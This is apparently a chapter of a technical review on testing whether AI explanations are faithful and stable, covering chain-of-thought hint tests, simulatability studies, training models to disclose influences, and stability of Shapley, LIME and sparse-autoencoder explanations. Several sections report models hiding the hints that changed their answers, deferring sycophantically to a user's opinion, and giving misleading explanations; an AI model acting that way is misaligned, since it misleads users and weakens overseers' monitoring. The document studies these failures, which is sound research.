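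Part of this variation comes from the classification method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These disagreements make small differences between models meaningless, but they can't account for a gap of 50 points. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that searching for keywords isn't enough, because a model can mention a hint while double-checking an answer it reached on other grounds. They used a language model as the judge instead, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time.

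The result also depends on which text the tester checks. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including any mention of the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

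Hints are also unrepresentative of the things that influence a model. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a tester could get nearly any result by choosing the hints. Newer models follow hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model that ignores planted hints may still give false reasons for the rest of its behavior.

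### Grading the effect of an edit

The second test uses ordinary changes to the input instead of hints. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova and colleagues inserted words that changed a model's prediction, then checked whether its explanation mentioned them. This works for models of any strength, since even a good model should respond to relevant information. But the test covers only edits that change the final answer, and it counts every mention equally.

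Siegel and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no outcome with a graded one in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024). They measured how far each insertion shifted the model's probabilities, and computed the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. An invented example shows the difference. A language model gives an applicant a 15% probability of denial, and the lender denies anyone above 50%. The tester makes four edits to the file, one at a time, and reads the new explanation each time:

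| Edit to the file | Rise in probability of denial | Does the explanation mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a delinquency | 40 points | Yes |
| Change the postcode | 30 points | No |
| Add two credit inquiries | 10 points | Yes |
| Add a hobby | 0 points | No |

Only editing the delinquency changes the decision, and the explanation mentions the delinquency, so the model gets a perfect score on the yes-or-no version. In the graded version, the correlation is only 0.32 because the explanations omit the postcode, the second most influential edit, and mention the inquiries, a minor one. If they mentioned the postcode instead of the inquiries, the correlation would be 0.95. The graded version also gives no credit to a model that repeats the entire file in every explanation, since its mentions would be unrelated to the effects.

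Matton and colleagues tested concepts instead of words in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). A language model identifies the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age, and edits them. The tester then compares each concept's measured effect on the answers with how often the explanations present it as influential. Mayne and colleagues report that, by this measure, models were less faithful on ethical questions.

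Edited text can be unrealistic, just as photographs with grey patches are. Random insertions often produce sentences nobody would write, and when Mayne and colleagues applied Matton's method to breast cancer records, some of the edited records described medically impossible patients. Changing one thing at a time also misses effects that depend on a combination of factors. In the loan model, giving a short credit history to an applicant with low utilisation has no effect, so a tester who tried only that edit would conclude that an explanation was right to leave credit history out.

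A mention is a crude measure, too. "The applicant's new delinquency is not a concern" mentions the delinquency and gets its effect backwards.

### Altering the reasoning text

The first two tests change the question. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), changed the chain of thought itself and let the model answer from the altered version. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists their four changes:

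- Early answering removes the reasoning and asks for an answer straight away. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into the reasoning. If the model was following the text, the error should affect the answer.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning. The answer should stay the same, unless it depended on the particular wording.
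- Filler tokens replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols such as dots. If the answer survives, the content of the text wasn't needed.

The score is the share of answers that change. If a tester deletes the reasoning for 100 questions and 70 answers stay the same, the reasoning affected at most about 30. Lanham and colleagues found that Claude models' answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) injects errors into the reasoning and follows their effect on the rest of the text. It links the reasoning's causal role to the task's difficulty, which makes sense because a model that can answer an easy question immediately doesn't need to work through it in writing.

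An explanation can still be accurate even if the model didn't need it to reach its answer. A person who knows that 7 times 8 is 56 can write out a correct derivation without using it. The answer may also stay the same after a mistake is added to the explanation because the model noticed the error and corrected it, which is what a user would want.

Tutek and colleagues (2025) used a more invasive method that changes the model rather than the text. They retrain the model to "unlearn" one reasoning step at a time, then ask the question again without any chain of thought. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model relied on what that step expresses. This gets closer to the model's internal knowledge, but, as with removing and retraining with images, the tester ends up examining a slightly different model.

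### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava argue that tests with planted hints make chains of thought look less faithful than they are. A network computes its answer through a huge number of simultaneous operations, and a short text has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false.

The researchers tested three small models with a professor's suggestion, a hint in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested answer. In every combination of model, task and hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought omitted the hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful chains of thought. Replacing the chains of thought with dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. In the unlearning test, at least half of one model's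 scorable chains of thought contained a step the model relied on.

These results show that the texts often influenced the answer, but an influential text can still be misleading. Suppose the applicant's file contains a note that the branch manager would prefer to refuse the loan. The model writes several sentences about the delinquency and denies the loan. When the tester replaces those sentences with dots, the model approves the loan. The text passes the filler test, but it omits the manager's note. Without that note, the model would have argued for approval. In their causal analysis, Zaman and Srivastava found a similar effect, in which a hint could exert part of its influence through a chain of thought that never mentioned it.

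Their other argument is about luck. They generated 128 texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. If n texts moved to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the estimate for that question is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's suggestion, one model's chance of mentioning the hint at least once rose from a low rate to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata hint and the black squares, extra attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model leaves the hint out for lack of space. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its explanations would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, whatever its reasons for leaving it out of the others. A loan applicant receives only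 one explanation, so the rate at k = 1 is the one that matters to her.

Some evidence also suggests that the model's internal activity contains more about the hint than its text does. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports an experiment with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Probes applied *before* the model had written any reasoning predicted its use of a hint as well as a language model that read the whole text did, and probes applied afterwards did better. An investigator can therefore find this information even when the text omits it, although the result doesn't establish that the model could have put it into words.

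Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful depends on what the explanation claims. An explanation that claims to list only some of the considerations is still true if it leaves out a hint. But "We denied the loan because of the delinquency" implies that the delinquency was enough, which is false if the manager's note made the difference. People who are given a reason for a decision usually assume that the reason was enough. So Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't discredit every step in a chain of thought, but an explanation of a decision fails seriously if it omits the deciding factor.

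The text a model writes can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued that chains of thought can stay informative despite being unfaithful. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness.

### Predicting the model's other answers

The fourth test checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the observer predicts the model's output for the explained input, from counterfactual simulation, where the observer predicts its output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation of one answer can easily reveal that answer.

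Mayne and colleagues built the largest positive case for self-explanations on this test. They used 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and seven datasets: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas for driverless cars. For each of 7,000 pairs of cases, the procedure was as follows:

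1. The model under test answers a yes-or-no question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second case. For six of the datasets, it is a real record that differs from the first in at most two features.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first case and answer and forecasts the answer to the second case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
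4. The model under test answers the second case, which shows whether each forecast was right.

Using real records avoids impossible patients, and changing two features at a time can reveal effects that depend on both. The cases should also be similar, because an explanation of one may not apply to a very different one. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work, in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more. This doesn't help an observer predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the observer also needs to know what weight the model assigns to the bill.

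The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes, on balance:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the increase in accuracy as a share of the largest increase possible. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, which is 7.4 points out of a possible 26, so its NSG is 28%. The researchers averaged the results of five predictors to avoid depending on one.

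| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
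| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped predictors for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not consistently better. Longer reasoning made little difference. For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanation given to the user helped predictors more than the full chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

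An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. In one dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict.

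NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where several models' explanations made predictions significantly worse and Gemma 3 12B's NSG was −30.4%. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that these models had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, rather than that their explanations concealed prejudice.

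Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. A predictor that always gave Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, more than twice the 35.6% achieved with the model's explanations.

### How much of the gain comes from the model's own account

An explanation might help a predictor without describing the model at all. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. In all five families, the models' own explanations helped the predictor more. For the best GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models', a gap of 4.3 points before rounding. The gap was between 1.7 and 3.0 points in the other families. They conclude that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making.

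Explanations from an outside model that saw only the question and the answer produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was a sensible account of why *any* capable model might give that answer. Only the small remainder is evidence of self-knowledge. A lender could get most of the benefit by asking a competitor's language model to explain its decisions, which would not serve the purpose of a right to an explanation.

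The predictors' own weaknesses also inflate the gain. Without explanations, they predicted far too often that the answer would change. The predictor gpt-oss-20b, for example, predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 18%. The three weaker predictors gained 11 or 12 points from explanations, while the two stronger ones gained only about 5. The gap is smaller when the gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement, at about a third for the weaker predictors and a little under a quarter for the stronger ones.

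*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by Hong and Roth, uses a similar design with both human and automated observers. Mayne and colleagues count it as another positive result.

### Harder behaviour to explain

Six months later, Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that arose in ordinary use and got a much less encouraging result. Their program runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for surprising responses. A second language model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the program renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names apparently caused the error, even though the model traced the arithmetic correctly.

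Each investigation yields claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The observer has to tell true claims from false ones. Untrained models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help any of five observers, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8.

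Tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, didn't help either. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool describes the activity in plain language, but its descriptions explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

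The two studies used different kinds of task. Mayne and colleagues used short lists of facts and yes-or-no answers, where a conventional explanation such as "he is over 60 and has chest pain" often identifies what matters. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising, so conventional explanations were likely to fail. A routine credit file is closer to the first kind of task. But people who contest a decision often do so because something odd has happened, and in those cases Karvonen and colleagues' result is the better guide.

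Studies also disagree about whether models have privileged access to themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical data about one of them, and the model that was learning about itself did no better than the other. This doesn't directly refute Mayne and colleagues, who compared explanations that models gave without such training, but it suggests that any advantage a model has in explaining itself is fragile.

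### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank raised a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-Consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024). Most of these tests compare one piece of a model's output with another, so they argued that the tests measure the model's self-consistency and reveal little about its internal computation. They proposed a measure, CC-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for the answer and for the explanation and checks whether both depend on the same parts of the input. As Young notes, they also found that different faithfulness measures gave different results on the same data.

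The objection is correct about explanations of *how* a model computes something. Suppose a model writes that it adds numbers column by column. An observer who believes this will predict all its correct sums, even if the network uses some other method. We can't distinguish the two methods by testing only the answers, unless they make different mistakes. CC-SHAP doesn't fully solve this problem, since an answer and a false explanation can depend on the same words.

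The objection is weaker against explanations of what a decision depends on, which include most reasons in a credit notice. If a text says that lower credit utilisation would have led to approval, the tester can lower the utilisation and run the model again. The result shows whether the statement is true, whatever happened inside the network. Part of faithfulness is describing correctly what a model would do, and checking the model's statements against its behaviour measures that part directly.

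Researchers have also begun to evaluate the tests themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a framework for examining how reliable existing chain-of-thought metrics are.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can also use a test that scores explanations to train models. Hase and Potts ran a model with and without a hint, then had a second model read the reasoning and predict what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was correct, they used the reasoning as a good example for training. If it was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and the researchers kept the new version if it led to a correct prediction.

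On a set of logic problems, training raised the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across the main experiments with hints, it raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points. Instructing models to be faithful worked much less well than training them. In one case, gpt-oss-120b had to judge whether a woman was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, after the user had said she wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, the model still deferred to the user but disclosed it. It wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would change its answer to match the user's view, then answered no.

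The improvement was narrow. When Hase and Potts used varied follow-up questions instead of hints, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and in two of the four main settings this came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning texts. Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Training also made the models' answers less accurate, usually by 1 or 2 points. Zaman and Srivastava warn that optimising for mentions of hints may produce more of those mentions without making explanations more faithful in other respects.

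Karvonen and colleagues used broader training data. They used the results of thousands of real edits to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. This also improved the models' answers about planted hints, which the training hadn't targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always reported that hints stating the user's opinion had mattered. After training, it reported this in 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't.

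Training the same model to write open-ended explanations failed by comparison. The explanations included the user's opinion as an influence 84% of the time when it had mattered and 82% of the time when it hadn't. On the surprising behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the claims in them were specific and confident but often wrong.

It therefore seems better to train models to answer narrow questions that someone can check than to give general reasons. For a lender, the obvious question is whether lower credit utilisation would have changed the decision. The lender can lower the utilisation in the applicant's file, run the model several times and tell the applicant what happened, without asking the model to explain itself.

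## Measuring stability

In a stability test, someone changes one thing and measures how far the explanation moves. There are five common things to change:

- She can rerun the same method on the same case.
- She can change the input slightly.
- She can change the reference input or another setting of the method.
- She can retrain the model to equal accuracy and explain the new version.
- She can switch to a different explanation method.

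Researchers use "stability", "robustness" and "consistency" more or less interchangeably for these properties, and *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) found no agreed names for the measures. Two simple measures work for all five changes. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common. Rank correlation compares the full rankings and is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

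The table compares four changed lists with the loan applicant's original Shapley values (H 2, U 2, D 3 and Q 2.5). It leaves out rerunning because an exact Shapley calculation has no randomness.

| What changes | New values (H, U, D, Q) | Top-two overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: utilisation falls just below the cut-off for "high" | 0, 0, 3, 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference: the comparison person also has a short history | 0, 4, 3, 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
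| Model: new weights, same decisions | 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Method: one-at-a-time replacement | 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | 0 | −0.78 |

A perfect score on these measures doesn't establish faithfulness, since a letter that always names the delinquency and the inquiries would get one.

### Running the method again

Any change between reruns on the same case is an error, and LIME can cause such errors because it generates its copies at random. For the loan model, suppose each of n copies keeps each of the applicant's factors with probability one half, and all copies count equally. The standard error of each fitted weight is then about 2/√n. With 100 copies, the standard error is 0.2, and H or U replaces Q in the top two in about 7% of runs. With 1,000 copies, this practically never happens.

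The noise comes from the product H·U. A weighted sum can't represent this product, so the weight on H depends on how many copies happened to keep U. If the model only added up its four factors, every run would give the same weights.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of variation by averaging the total difference between a first explanation and several reruns. LIME's explanations varied very little for a logistic regression, a simple and nearly additive model, on a German dataset of loan applicants. Only MAPLE, another method that fits local approximations, often varied much more. But the paper cites earlier studies in which reruns gave drastically different explanations, so testers should measure the variation on their own models.

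Instability from random sampling is the easiest kind to reduce. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of altered copies of each input that LIME uses until its explanations stopped changing significantly. For tables of data about people, this took 3,000 copies.

### Changing the input slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The tester searches within a distance ε of the input x for the nearby input x′ that makes this ratio largest:

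$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for x. The measure estimates the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply a function can change near a point. When the features are categories, small changes to x make little sense, so the tester compares x with real cases close to it.

The loan model shows that an explanation can be faithful and still have a high ratio. Suppose utilisation counts as high from 80% upwards and the applicant is at exactly 80%. At 79%, her score drops from 9.5 to 5.5 and the lender approves the loan. Her Shapley values for H and U both fall from 2 to 0, so the list changes by √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, and the ratio is 2.83 per percentage point. If utilisation falls only to 79.9%, the ratio is 28.3, and it grows without limit as the change in utilisation shrinks. Yet the list is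 correct on both sides of the cut-off. The two rank-based measures have the opposite weakness, since both give a perfect stability score even though the decision has changed.

One remedy is to divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. The score changed by 4, so the ratio is 2.83/4 = 0.71, however small the change in utilisation. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* describes related measures by Agarwal and colleagues, which compare the relative change in an explanation with the change in the input, the model's internal representation or its output.

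The Lipschitz ratio also depends on the size of the values a method assigns. The replacement list moves by 5.66 at the same cut-off, twice as far as the Shapley list, because it gives H and U values twice as large. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of the ratio is ideal in general, and use it to compare methods. Such comparisons are hard to interpret unless the methods share a scale. LIME's random variation also doesn't shrink as the inputs get closer together, so dividing it by a tiny distance gives a very large ratio. The tester should first fix the random seed or measure the variation between reruns.

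The experiments still found changes in explanations that were too large to dismiss. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a little noise to a handwritten digit, the classifier's confidence barely moved, but some explanations changed greatly, especially those from LIME and from occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, a nearly invisible change lowered the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

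In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested pixel-importance maps for 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They made the maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on an image with its activity on a reference image. When they randomly shifted each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disrupt the map altered it far more, and one moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it while the network still recognised the truck.

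The 30% figure overstates how much random noise visibly changes the maps. Top-k overlap counts a pixel as lost even if a neighbouring pixel replaces it, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the maps' overall shape. They also argue that the gradient maps were correct before and after each change. A gradient describes the network's sensitivity at one input, and that sensitivity had changed. But a doctor using a map to choose a biopsy site needs one that also holds for a slightly different scan, so the results give her good reason for caution.

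Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should be more stable than its model depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for bugs wants to see the model's erratic reactions, while a scientist studying a disease wants the patterns the model relies on consistently. The loan applicant's interests are closer to the developer's. If she is at 80% utilisation, the most useful thing the lender could tell her about is the sudden drop just below that level.

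Explanations may also be less stable for some groups of people than for others. Dai and colleagues compared stability by sex or race across 36 combinations of dataset, model and method, and found a significant difference in five. Chance alone would produce about two, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

### Changing the reference or the settings

When the comparison person has none of the four factors, the lender's top two reasons are the delinquency and the inquiries. If the lender instead compares the applicant with someone who also has a short history, short history (H) gets 0 because it no longer differs between them, and high utilisation (U) gets the whole joint penalty of 4. The top two reasons become high utilisation and the delinquency, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

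Both lists add up to 9.5, and each is faithful to its comparison. A notice that doesn't identify the person used for comparison omits part of the explanation, and the applicant can't tell which list she received. Image explanations have the same weakness. According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) showed that saliency methods are very sensitive to the choice of reference.

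Settings can matter as much. In the LIME-style fit to the loan model, short history (H) and high utilisation (U) each get a weight of 4p, where p is the chance that an altered copy keeps each factor. At p = 0.6 that weight is 2.4, and the top two reasons are the delinquency and the inquiries. At p = 0.8 it is 3.2, and short history and high utilisation become the top two. Generating more copies makes the result at each setting more repeatable but doesn't make the two results agree. A tester can find this disagreement only by repeating the method across every setting the lender could reasonably have chosen.

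### Retraining the model

Two models can make the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose the lender retrains its model and gets new weights:

$$s' = 5 \cdot H \cdot U + 1.5 \cdot D + 1.5 \cdot Q$$

With the same cut-off of 6, both versions deny exactly the applicants who have H, U and at least one of D and Q, so they have the same accuracy on any data. But the Shapley values for our applicant change from 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 to 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the other two reasons replace her top two. If the lender retrained every quarter, its letters could give her new reasons each time even if it approved the same applicants.

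Both lists are faithful, since each describes its own model's score. To check whether anything relevant to the applicant has changed, the tester can explain the decision instead of the score. The Shapley values for the decision depend only on which applicants the lender approves, so they are the same under both versions.

Models with equal accuracy usually disagree about some applicants, so explanations of their decisions can differ too. This matters most to a researcher who wants to learn about the world from a model. If explanations of ten equally accurate models point to ten different reasons for default, the data haven't established why borrowers default. An applicant needs to know only about the model used to decide her case.

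### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Some explanation tools are themselves trained, and retraining one can change the explanation even if the model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had about 32,000 features and received the same data in the same order, so only the random seed differed.

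The researchers paired the features one to one. Each feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. They counted a pair as shared if matching by each direction gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of features still appeared in only one autoencoder.

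Some of these unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature would activate. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity to it of only 0.10. An engineer who found a feature for missed payments in one autoencoder could easily fail to find it in another.

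Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting an average similarity of 0.80 between runs for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features. Paulo and Belrose had found TopK more dependent on the seed than an older design. The two papers measure stability differently, which explains part of the conflict. If 60% of feature pairs match perfectly and the other 40% have a similarity of 0.5, the average is 0.80 but only 60% of features are shared. *Position* also tests TopK on artificial data with 16 true features, where it scored 0.97 against 0.63 for the standard design. But in that test the autoencoder was given the right number of features and the right sparsity, which nobody knows for a real language model.

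It also matters what the unstable features do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, and many of these features responded to word fragments or punctuation. The individual features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the model's activity.

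Gerasimov and colleagues then built autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often, and these reconstructed the model's activity about as well as ordinary autoencoders. The engineer has to train several autoencoders to find such features. Further training made some of the chosen features less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction and that she may lose useful information by leaving them out.

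Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens (pieces of text) reconstructed model activity only modestly worse than a reference trained on 500 million. Yet for one autoencoder design on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of their features strictly matched the reference, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens.

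### Using another method

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and the signs of their scores. Nearly all of them ignored the sizes of the scores, which they considered incomparable between methods.

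Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on real data. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

These figures need a comparison with chance. Krishna and colleagues measured the overlap between methods' top five features on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features. Any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three, and two random lists share 71% on average, so a fairly high overlap is little evidence that two methods agree.

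On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, while the second estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods make different claims, as with faithfulness metrics.

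Practitioners don't usually resolve disagreements between explanations that way. In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations. When KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, disagreed with another method, they chose it 66.7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition rewards plausibility rather than faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements in their own work, but that figure comes from only 14 people. Seven used rules of thumb, five had no method and two measured fidelity.

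Agreement between methods wouldn't prove an explanation right, either. When p is one half, the LIME-style fit gives the loan applicant exactly the same list as Shapley values, but both give the wrong answer for H if she asks how correcting one entry would change her score.

### What the remedies cost

Averaging over more random copies makes a method repeatable, but halving the noise takes four times as many copies. SmoothGrad averages over nearby inputs instead, which changes the meaning of the explanation. If a lender averaged Shapley values equally over applicants just above and just below the utilisation cut-off, H and U would get 1 each, although the correct values are 2 on one side and 0 on the other.

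A lender could report an interval for each weight. With 100 copies, the LIME-style weights are 2 ± 0.4 for H and 2.5 ± 0.4 for Q, so the lender shouldn't claim to know which ranks higher. Intervals make a notice longer and less decisive, and they cover only the uncertainty that someone has measured. With 10,000 copies, the interval for H shrinks to 2 ± 0.04, which looks precise but excludes the 4 points the applicant would gain by correcting her history.

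Certified stability is a mathematical guarantee that nearby inputs can't receive very different explanations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves one for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME. The explanation can change by at most L times the distance between two inputs, where

$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

The numerator is the model's steepest gradient, and σ is the spread of the noise that the method averages over. Doubling σ halves the limit, but the explanation then describes a wider region and less of the individual case. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) proves a limit of 4L(ε + r) for its method, EVA. Here L is the limit on the model's steepness, ε is the radius of the region EVA examines, and r is how far the input may move. As r approaches zero,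 the limit falls only to 4Lε, so it can be very loose for tiny changes.

Neither guarantee covers the loan model, because its score jumps at a cut-off and so has no maximum steepness. The outputs of models built from decision trees jump in the same way.

Developers can also change the model. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained networks with a penalty that keeps their built-in explanations stable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree more, and lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement. In the loan model, the Shapley and replacement lists would agree if the developer removed the product H·U and let each factor count separately. But if a short history is risky only when combined with high utilisation, this change would make the lender's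 predictions worse.

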